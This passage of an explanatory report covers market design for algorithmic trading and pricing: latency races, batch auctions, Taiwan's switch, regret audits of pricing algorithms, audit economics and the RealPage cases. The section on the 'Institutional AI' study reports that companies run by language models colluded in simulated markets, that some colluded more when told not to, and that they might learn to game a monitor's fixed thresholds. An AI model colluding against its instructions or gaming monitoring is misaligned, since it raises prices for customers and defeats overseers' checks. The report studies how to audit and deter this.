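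The average race was worth only about £2. Together, race profits came to 0.42 basis points of trading volume, or 42 pence on every £10,000 traded. The Bank for International Settlements' summary of the study (2021) puts the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

The cost is 0.53 basis points when spread over only the trading outside races. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17 percent cheaper. Nobody redesigned the exchange to test this, and the calculation assumes that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving and that the new rules would not raise their other costs. An investor who buys £10,000 of shares would save about 50 pence and could easily ignore it, but the firms that win most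 of the races have a strong reason to care about the total.

Inspection was essential even though no program had broken a rule, because the researchers needed confidential records that only an official could demand. They used these records to audit the market's design rather than any one participant.

### Why exchanges keep the race

If batch auctions lowered costs, an exchange should be able to win customers by offering them. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that the large exchanges have not done so because of what they sell.

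American exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Any exchange can trade almost any listed share, and an exchange may not execute a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Traders can therefore switch exchanges easily, and competition has pushed the average fee down to a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges don't face the same competition when they sell speed, because only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers or sell its fastest data, and neither helps a trader race others on the New York Stock Exchange. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from such services in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. If that revenue grew by 10 percent a year, it would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

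An exchange is thus much like an airline reservation system that sold prominent places on its screen. The exchange sells customers an advantage over one another, and each customer has to buy it because the others do.

In the model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would gain trade quickly because its better prices would attract traders, and it could charge for the improvement. But its competitors could copy the new rules. Competition would then push fees back down, and no exchange could still sell speed. Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year from speed. One switches and earns $30 million in the first year, then nothing once the other copies it. By the fourth year, it has earned less in total than if it had never switched. Both exchanges can foresee this, so both keep the old rules. Pricing programs in simulated markets avoided cutting prices for a similar reason.

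The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American exchanges, could require batch auctions. Its chair said in 2014 that she was wary of rules meant to set an optimal trading speed, but was open to solutions that exchanges might adopt on their own. Budish and colleagues propose a middle course they call a push, such as temporarily barring other exchanges from copying the first one to switch to batch auctions, much as a patent protects an inventor. Their rough calculations suggest a small push would be enough.

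The theory fits the record, but so does the exchanges' simpler explanation that their customers prefer to trade continuously. Budish is the best-known advocate of batch auctions and helped write both the measurement study and the theory, so evidence from people with other interests is especially valuable. The best such evidence comes from a country that took the opposite course.

### What happened when Taiwan gave up batch auctions

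The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. It had been the only large exchange to rely mainly on batch auctions, so the change was a rare chance to compare the two systems. But it came during the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes the comparison harder.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko concluded in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021) that trading became more expensive, but the market maker Citadel Securities concluded in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) that it became cheaper. The table compares the two studies.

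| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese shares studied | 100 largest companies | All listed shares |
| Periods compared | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | The year before and the year after the switch |
| Comparison market | Similar shares in South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Measure of trading cost | Distance between the price paid and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices | How much prices moved over two minutes |
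| Change in trading cost | Up 5.1 percent, or about 1.1 basis points | Down 0.08 to 0.2 basis points |

Indriawan and colleagues split the cost of trading into two parts. The first is market makers' losses when prices move against them just after a trade, which should include losses to latency arbitrage. The second covers their remaining costs and their profits. Compared with Korea, the first part rose by 36 percent after the switch and the second fell by 11 percent. The second part had been almost four times as large, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The rise supports the theory about stale prices, but the fall suggests that continuous trading has benefits the theory leaves out. For example, market makers may find it cheaper to manage their holdings when they can trade at any moment.

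Citadel Securities estimated the spread from price movements because, it argued, auctions have no publicly quoted spread. This is a poor substitute because prices also move when there is news. Indriawan and colleagues instead used the best unfilled buy and sell orders after each auction, which the exchange did publish. This is closer to a true spread, though still an approximation. Even if Citadel's figures are right, the saving is small. Its headline range of 550 million to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year is at most 0.002% of the value traded, or 0.2 basis points.

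Citadel's evidence on the size of the order book is better. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, with no similar increase in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares on offer at the single best price. Both findings could be true. If so, small investors paid a little more, while some large investors, who need to buy beyond the best price, may have paid less.

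The studies' estimates of the increase in trading volume are closer than they look. Citadel reports that trading rose by an extra 15 percent in Taiwan, which is the difference between a 95 percent rise there and an 80 percent rise in Hong Kong. But if volume in both markets had started at 100, it would have reached 195 in Taiwan and 180 in Hong Kong, a difference of only about 8 percent. That is not far from the 5.8 percent increase that Indriawan and colleagues found relative to Korea. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably generated the additional trades, whereas Citadel treats them as a benefit to investors.

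The pandemic complicates both studies. Indriawan and colleagues left February, March and April 2020 out of their main comparison, but found similar results with those months included. Citadel's two periods include the worst of the turmoil. A comparison market corrects for the pandemic only if the pandemic affected it in the same way, and neither study can prove that. Taiwan also introduced new order types along with continuous trading, and these may have caused some of the effects.

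Citadel Securities makes money from fast trading, and the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, republished Citadel's study. Its methods therefore need careful checking, but its results shouldn't be dismissed, and some academics agree with part of them. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang found better liquidity and more accurate prices in the shares of small and medium-sized companies after the switch to continuous trading. They also found that faster traders got more of the gains and that individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Indriawan and colleagues studied only the largest companies and found no change in overall cost for the least traded of those shares. Continuous trading may therefore have raised costs for the busiest shares and lowered them for less traded ones. Citadel, however,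 found the largest improvements in the busiest shares, which is hard to reconcile with either academic study.

This evidence does not settle the merits of the proposal by Budish, Cramton and Shim, because Taiwan's five-second interval was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second they suggested. Market makers could still escape most sniping with the shorter interval, and traders would wait far less. Taiwan had earlier cut its interval from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall. Taiwan's experience does not show whether a further cut would have been better than abandoning auctions.

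### The changes that exchanges have accepted

European exchanges have for years run batch auctions, called periodic auctions, alongside their continuous order books. These grew quickly in 2018 after new European Union rules capped "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they are executed. Some market participants complained that the auctions were a way around the caps, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (2018). By April 2026 the auctions handled 13 percent of share trading in the region, against 52 percent for continuous public order books, according to *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) by Virtu, another market maker.

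This growth shows that exchanges will offer batch auctions when a regulation makes them profitable, which is roughly what Budish and colleagues mean by a push. It is weaker evidence that batch auctions can replace continuous trading. Aldridge reports that ESMA, the European Union's market regulator, found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of orders in periodic auctions took their price from another market. An auction that copies its price from a continuous order book cannot run without that order book. Still, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked the auctions to smaller losses for market makers from trading with better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts.

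ESMA (2026) has since asked for evidence on how Europe's stock markets are changing and promised a response in the second half of 2026. The law firm Linklaters reports that ESMA asks whether the decline of public order books is affecting how prices form. Better Finance (2026), which represents investors, worries that less trading now takes place where everyone can see it. It cites ESMA's figures that continuous trading on the main regulated markets fell from about 35 percent of turnover in 2022 to 27 percent in 2025. The EBF, a federation of European banks, prefers to let investors choose among different kinds of market. Any decision on periodic auctions will therefore also involve a wider argument about trading in private.

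Exchanges can also delay orders. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. The delay applies equally to a market maker's cancellation and a sniper's purchase, so it does not change which arrives first. It protects orders whose price IEX itself updates, because the exchange can adjust them while the sniper's order is still waiting. A delay that applied to purchases and sales but not to cancellations would protect market makers too. In the example of the stale $10.01 offer, the market maker's cancellation could arrive 300 microseconds after the snipers' orders and still take effect first. Aquilina and colleagues list five such "speed bumps" that exchanges proposed between 2015 and 2019, and note that regulators have not broadly agreed on them.

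Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, chose to sell priority openly. It used to handle transactions in order of arrival, and traders chasing the same opportunity sent many copies of a transaction in the hope that one arrived first. In April 2025 it introduced Timeboost, a second-price auction held every minute. For the next minute, the winner's transactions go straight into the queue, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds.

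*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2026) compares the two months before and after the change. Repeated transactions fell relative to four similar networks, and the platform's revenue rose. A simpler comparison of Arbitrum alone before and after the change puts the fall at roughly 36 to 44 percent. Because only one network made the change, some other event could have contributed, but the results match the predictions of the paper's model.

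Unlike batch auctions, Timeboost gives the platform's owner a reason to end the race. But it leaves stale prices as exposed as before. A trader with a guaranteed head start can still buy something worth $10.10 for $10.01, and whoever posted the old price still loses. The auction mainly redirects to the platform money that traders would have wasted on the race. A stock exchange that copied it would keep its income from speed, and investors would probably still pay for it through the spread. Online marketplaces faced the same conflict, because they could lose income by steering shoppers towards cheaper sellers.

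### What batching would not catch

Some dangers of algorithmic trading don't depend on whose order arrives first. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth ran an old program that sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Auctions every tenth of a second would still have given that program 27,000 chances to trade in that time. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs before using them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. A regulator has to inspect firms to know whether they comply.

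Traders can also use programs to deceive. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On one exchange, about 36 percent of his small orders traded, but only 0.08 percent of the large ones did. To show this, prosecutors needed records of orders that never led to a trade. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. A sniper's program would contain no comparable evidence of deception, because sniping does not require misleading anyone.

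Batching would make spoofing harder, because nobody else sees an order that a trader places and cancels within one interval. But a spoofer could still leave a large order in the auction at a price where it was unlikely to trade, and the exchange would publish it afterwards among the unfilled orders. Batching would do even less to prevent insider trading, since someone who knows of a secret takeover can buy just as profitably in an auction.

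Each approach can also make the other easier. Budish (2016) argues that batch auctions simplify the market for regulators as well as traders. Investigators would no longer need to work out which of two messages arrived first when they were a few microseconds apart, which the London exchange's computers got wrong in about 4 percent of races. But someone would have to audit the exchange, because it could secretly sell a favored customer a later deadline or an early look at the orders.

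### Testing batch auctions across shares

Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took orders from a continuous market and rematched them in auctions one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same. With auctions one minute apart, price crashes were significantly less severe. But traders would send different orders under different rules, so a replay cannot show what would happen if an exchange adopted such auctions. Jagannathan therefore calls for carefully designed experiments in real markets.

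A regulator could assign shares at random to continuous trading, auctions every tenth of a second or auctions every second. The SEC began a trial on this scale in 2016, testing wider price steps on the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies, chosen at random. Every exchange would have to follow the same rule for a given share, or traders could avoid the auctions by trading elsewhere. The regulator should group the shares by trading volume before assigning them, since the effects in Taiwan seem to have differed between heavily and lightly traded ones.

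The trial would need more shares to detect a smaller effect. Suppose changes in trading cost over the trial normally have a standard deviation of 20 percent across shares. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the 17 percent saving that Aquilina and colleagues predict, the trial would need about 22 shares in each group. To detect a 5 percent change, as in Taiwan, it would need about 250 in each group. Besides the cost of small and large trades, researchers should measure how quickly prices respond to news and how often orders go unfilled.

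Such a trial would probably miss some of the long-term benefit, because trading firms would keep paying for fast connections as long as other shares still traded continuously. It could show whether spreads narrowed, but not how much the industry would save by ending the race for speed. It also could not show whether exchanges would choose batch auctions for themselves. To test that, a regulator could offer one exchange a few years in which no competitor may copy its auctions. If the exchange gained customers, this would support the theory that fear of imitation had held the industry back. If traders stayed away even though the auctions were cheaper, exchanges would have a much better case that their customers want to trade continuously.

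## How auditing and institutional design can be combined: pricing algorithms

Pricing programs can overcharge customers without breaking any rule. The simulated sellers described earlier learned to keep prices high without communicating, and American courts now generally require evidence of an agreement to treat high prices as illegal collusion. An inspector who read the programs' code would find only a method for learning from past profits. New market rules may not be enough either, because operators can switch to programs that get around them.

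*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that tests whether a seller sets prices in its own self-interest. A competing seller charges the price that earns it the most given its competitors' prices, while a colluding seller charges more and gives up the profit it could have made by undercutting them. An auditor can estimate that lost profit from the seller's own sales records, without reading the code, seeing competitors' records or proving that anyone agreed to anything. Because the records come from ordinary use, a program cannot pass by behaving well only under test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

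### Measuring the profit a seller gave up

The audit measures the seller's calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is what the product costs the seller, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The replacement rule σ changes every instance of one price the seller charged to another, such as every 0.66 to 0.60, while competitors' prices stay the same. A seller that responds well to its market has a regret close to zero whatever the other sellers do.

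Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices exceed those values. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude on 0.60 and 0.66, both earn more.

While the second seller charges 0.66, the first seller can charge any price p up to 0.66 and sell to a share 0.942 − p of buyers. At 0.60 it sells to 34.2 percent and earns 0.5 × 0.342, or about 0.171 a round. At 0.52 it would sell to 42.2 percent and earn 0.42 × 0.422, or about 0.177. Its regret is about 0.006 a round, so it fails any test that allows less. The second seller earns 0.120 and could earn 0.130 by charging 0.56. The test has to be strict to detect differences this small.

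An audit using ordinary regret, which compares a seller's results with the best single price, would miss some collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, its competitor's price. It earns 0.178 a round, slightly more than any single price would have, so its ordinary regret is below zero. But its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

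Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) strengthen this point in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. They prove that a seller can draw a competitor that uses a common kind of low-regret program into charging high prices much of the time, while both keep their ordinary regret low. But the two sellers cannot both have low calibrated regret at such prices. The larger firm in the earlier example, which kept its price low for 1,000 days to deter a newcomer, would probably fail the stricter test of calibrated regret too, because the newcomer stayed out and a high price would have earned the firm more on those days.

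### Why the auditor has to judge costs

An auditor seldom knows exactly what a product costs the seller. The test therefore gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using the cost, within an allowed range, that makes the seller's regret lowest. The table shows how this affects the first seller when it charges 0.60.

| Assumed cost | Most profitable price | Profit at that price | Profit at 0.60 | Regret |
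|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the true cost) | 0.52 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.001 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 |

If the auditor accepts costs of up to 0.26, the collusive price looks like an honest seller's best choice. Overstating the cost by only 0.05 halves the measured regret. The second seller would need to claim a cost of about 0.38 instead of its actual 0.2.

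This can happen without anyone lying. In simulations of the same market, Hartline, Wang and Zhang gave two Q-learning programs their true costs and let them compete for a million rounds. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

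The auditor therefore has to investigate what the product reasonably costs, using evidence such as invoices and wages. Regulators could also require companies that supply pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that some sellers will still pass the audit by acting as if their costs were higher, since sellers could do that before they had algorithms. This is a serious gap, because every member of a cartel could do it at once. Still, the auditor has to determine what a product costs, which accountants know how to do, rather than why a program chose its prices.

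### Estimating sales at other prices

For each round, the seller has to record the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what would have happened at other prices. Suppose a program randomly charges 0.52 in 90 percent of rounds and 0.60 in the other 10 percent. Whenever it charges 0.60, the auditor divides the quantity sold by 0.1, so sales of 0.34 count as 3.4. The other rounds count as zero. Over many rounds, the average comes to 0.34, which is what the seller would have sold per round if it had always charged 0.60. Because the program chose at random, it could not have reserved one of the prices for rounds when demand was low. The seller can use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices with the stated probabilities.

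The original audit required the program to try every possible price now and then. An operator could meet this requirement by making an existing program occasionally pick a random price, but this sacrifices some profit, and a shop may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. The 2025 version drops the requirement. If a seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. These are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try, since sales do not rise when a price goes up. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

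Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret. A shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00 loses almost nothing in the audit, because the auditor assumes the higher price would earn at most one cent more per sale. In the two-seller market, the first seller can earn 0.177 a round. It never has to try a price below 0.27, because even at 0.27 it would earn only 0.17 if every buyer bought from it. But it must try enough prices near its usual one, or the pessimistic assumption will make it look collusive.

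### How much data the audit needs

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For the test to be reliable, the number of rounds should be at least

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the lowest probability with which the program tries any price it uses. The test then passes a seller whose regret is below r and fails one whose regret is above 2r. Suppose there are five prices up to 1, the program tries each at least 2 percent of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of error. To fail a seller with a regret of 0.006 and pass one with 0.003, the auditor needs about 100 billion rounds. Even the *New York Times* website, with 25 million advertising slots a day, would take 11 years to produce that many.

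The formula gives the amount of data needed in the worst case, so a real test may need far less. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales and leave developing a test that needs less data to future research.

Honest sellers can also fail the audit. A program that learns badly has high regret even if it never colludes. Hartline and colleagues reply that good learning programs are easy to get, so requiring one is not a great burden. A harder case is a new shop that charges little at first to win loyal customers. The formula counts only the profit from the current round, so the shop would seem to be giving up profit needlessly.

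A program that plans for its competitors' reactions may also fail the audit, as intended. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer explained that courts do not forbid sellers to match each other's high prices because it is nearly impossible to order a firm to ignore how its competitors will respond. The audit would make such an order enforceable for programs. Existing law imposes no such duty, so a legislature would have to create this new market rule, or a marketplace could make it a condition of selling there.

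### How rules reduce the number of audits

Suppose cheating earns a firm g, an audit detects it with probability d, and a firm that is caught loses g and pays a fine F. If the regulator audits a share a of firms, a cheat can expect to gain

g − a × d × (F + g).

Cheating stops being profitable when the audit rate is at least

a = g / (d × (F + g)).

With a gain of 1, a fine of 9 and a detection rate of one half, the regulator has to audit 20 percent of firms. If a change in market rules cuts the gain to 0.2, auditing about 4 percent is enough. A marketplace that rewards price cuts, as in the simulations by Johnson and colleagues, could reduce the gain from collusion. If the gain is 10, the required audit rate is 105 percent, so even auditing every firm would not deter cheating, and the regulator has to change the rules or raise the fine. With a gain of 1, if the logs from the pricing audit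 raised the detection rate from one half to 1, the required audit rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent.

Fewer audits also mean fewer false accusations. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 honest firms and wrongly accuses 2 percent of those it audits. It will wrongly accuse four firms a year at the 20 percent audit rate, but about one at the 4 percent rate. Raising the fine from 9 to 99 would cut the audit rate to 2 percent, but each wrongly accused firm would then pay 11 times as much.

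*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this trade-off in scoring systems such as credit scores. In its model, welfare is highest when audits are just intensive enough to deter cheating. A company that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties. This difference is a reason not to let the company alone decide how to enforce its rules.

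In the same model, a scoring rule and an audit can substitute for each other. Suppose a rejected loan applicant can exaggerate her assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a credential at a cost of 0.6. A loan is worth 1 to her, and if the lender catches her cheating, she loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5 percent of exaggerated claims, cheating costs her 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, so she cheats. If it detects 20 percent, cheating costs 0.6, as much as the credential. If the lender halves the weight of assets in the score, she has to exaggerate twice as much to make up the same shortfall, which costs 0.4, and a detection rate of 10 percent is enough to bring the cost of cheating to 0.6. Without audits, the lender might have to ignore assets altogether, which would disadvantage applicants who report them honestly.

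Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that an audit always detects a false report, which reduces the required rate to g/(F + g). In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the maximum fee, checking about 5 percent of drivers would be enough. But at exactly the rate the formula gives, drivers expect to pay the same whether or not they cheat, so everyone might cheat. Das and colleagues plan for the worst equilibrium, which here means auditing slightly more often. They also show that a regulator gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing what people report, under assumptions that include no one person being able to affect the overall pattern.

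That assumption does not fit a market with a few large sellers. When the same few participants interact repeatedly, audits that adapt to their behaviour can be very effective. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner, such as a food bank, that repeatedly gives an item to whichever participant reports the greatest need. The planner cannot charge or fine anyone, but it can sometimes check the winner's claim afterwards and give that participant less in future if the claim was exaggerated. The number of audits this mechanism needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would roughly double it.

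### Standards that a mixture can defeat

Some standards cannot be enforced well, whatever penalties the regulator sets. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator with only black-box access can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market while every compliant one chooses to enter. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its system performs on test cases. Good results let the provider earn back more than the fee.

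Suppose the standard is 80 percent accuracy. A provider's fee is its initial stake. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2. A provider whose system is exactly 80 percent accurate can expect to break even. If the system is 90 percent accurate, the provider can expect its stake to grow by 10 percent with each test, and if it is 70 percent accurate, to shrink by 10 percent. A provider whose system falls below the standard therefore has no reason to enter, so the regulator does not have to prove that the system is bad.

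Licences can attract every compliant provider and no non-compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Suppose the standard requires 80 percent accuracy for both men and women. One program is 95 percent accurate for men and 75 percent for women, and another is the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that picks between them with equal probability for each case is 85 percent accurate for both groups and passes. A licence's expected value for the mixture is the average of its values for the two programs, so a licence that attracts the mixture must also attract at least one of the programs that fail.

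Checklists often have this problem, because a provider fails by missing any one item. The regulator could instead require an average accuracy above 85 percent across the two groups, which no mixture of these programs can reach. But that rule would also reject an honest program that is 82 percent accurate for both. Singh and colleagues say regulators have to choose between such losses when a standard lacks the right shape.

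The pricing audit seems to lack it too. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 every day, which is too much on quiet days and too little on busy ones. Records from only the quiet days or only the busy days would show high regret, but the two errors can cancel out when the records are combined, so the seller passes. Hartline, Long and Zhang acknowledge that a seller can escape the test by ignoring information it has. An auditor could reduce the problem by testing quiet and busy days separately, if it knew which were which.

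### Penalties for sellers run by language models

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of public rules, monitoring and penalties on simulated companies run by language models. In each market, two companies decided how much of each of two products to make, and the total quantities determined the prices. The companies could not communicate, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other company.

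The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, nothing discouraged collusion. In the second, the companies' instructions forbade it. In the third, a simple monitoring program checked quantities and market shares for signs that the companies were dividing the market, and penalised them under rules published in advance. Penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and persistent offenders faced suspension. Companies that went back to competing could earn credits towards lower fines. Each round, companies received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

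| Condition | Markets with severe collusion | Markets with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Instructions forbidding collusion | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Public rules with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

Instructions alone made little difference to collusion, and companies run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when told not to. Penalties reduced collusion for all three models tested and for every pairing of different models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing suppliers may protect less against collusion than the Q-learning experiments suggested.

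Many companies apparently changed course only after they were penalized, and the penalties did not work mainly by deterring them in advance. The monitoring program issued 427 fines, nearly five per market, and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets. This happened even though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out the same deterrence condition as the audit formula, that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from collusion.

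The notices may also have contributed, since they told companies what the program was monitoring and how to recover. The experiment had no condition with notices but no fines, which would have shown whether the fines mattered. The researchers also judged success with much the same measures of market shares and specialisation that triggered the fines, so companies could have learned to avoid the measured pattern while keeping prices high. The fall in profit suggests that they did compete more, although part of that fall came from the fines. The markets were also very simple, and the researchers warn that companies might learn to game fixed thresholds.

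### What the RealPage settlement controls

The best-known real case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued it, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that combines a rule with an audit. RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, and could train its models on non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complied.

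The data limits make it harder for landlords to coordinate through the software, because a landlord can't reliably tell from last year's rents whether a competitor has just cut its own. They also make the monitor's work manageable, since checking which data enter a program is much easier than determining why it recommended a rent.

But a program can obey these limits and still keep rents high. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations learned to collude by observing only each other's prices, and landlords can see many of their competitors' advertised rents. The regret audit was designed for this kind of collusion, but rents change too seldom for it to work well. Even a landlord with 50,000 apartments, each let once a year, would produce only 50,000 observations a year. Data limits are probably the more practical safeguard for rental housing, even though they don't rule out collusion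 based on advertised rents.

Other cases are testing how far existing law reaches. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord and a court has allowed a group of states to continue their case against RealPage and three landlords. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing platform. According to the complaint, the hotels gave the platform current non-public data, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed a very high share of its recommendations. The court held only that these allegations, if true, could amount to an illegal agreement.

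If other courts follow this reasoning, records of how often customers accept a program's recommendations will become important evidence. In September 2026 a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information. A company that records this to protect itself also makes an auditor's work easier.

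### New York's ban and the First Amendment

Some governments have gone further and banned rent-setting software, as San Francisco did in 2024. Hartline, Wang and Zhang object that bans also exclude programs that would make the market more competitive. But under a ban, the regulator does not have to estimate costs or collect billions of observations.

New York became the first state to ban algorithmic rent pricing, with a law that took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). Newsday reports that the law covers any software that advises landlords on rents, renewals, how many apartments to keep filled, or other lease terms. RealPage sued before the law took effect. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the software as a source of advice and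 the law as a ban on giving or receiving that advice. May's *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that RealPage was trying to weaken antitrust enforcement and long-standing limits on commercial speech.

In 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law. According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that James has asked the court to reconsider.

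The ruling is preliminary, and "marginally" suggests that the judge found the question close. But if the reasoning survives, it will matter how a legislature writes such rules. A law against recommending a rent restricts what a company may tell its customers, while a law against pooling competitors' confidential data restricts what the company does with information. The second may be easier to defend, though companies could challenge it too. Audit duties could also be open to challenge, because a company might argue that having to publish the results forces it to speak.

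The dispute could at least produce evidence on whether bans lower rents. Researchers could compare New York buildings whose landlords had used the software with similar buildings whose landlords had not, looking at rents on new leases before the ban, while it was fully in force, and after the injunction. If rents fell in the first group and then rose again, this would be good evidence that the software had kept them high. The researchers would need the landlords' or RealPage's records to know which landlords actually stopped using it.
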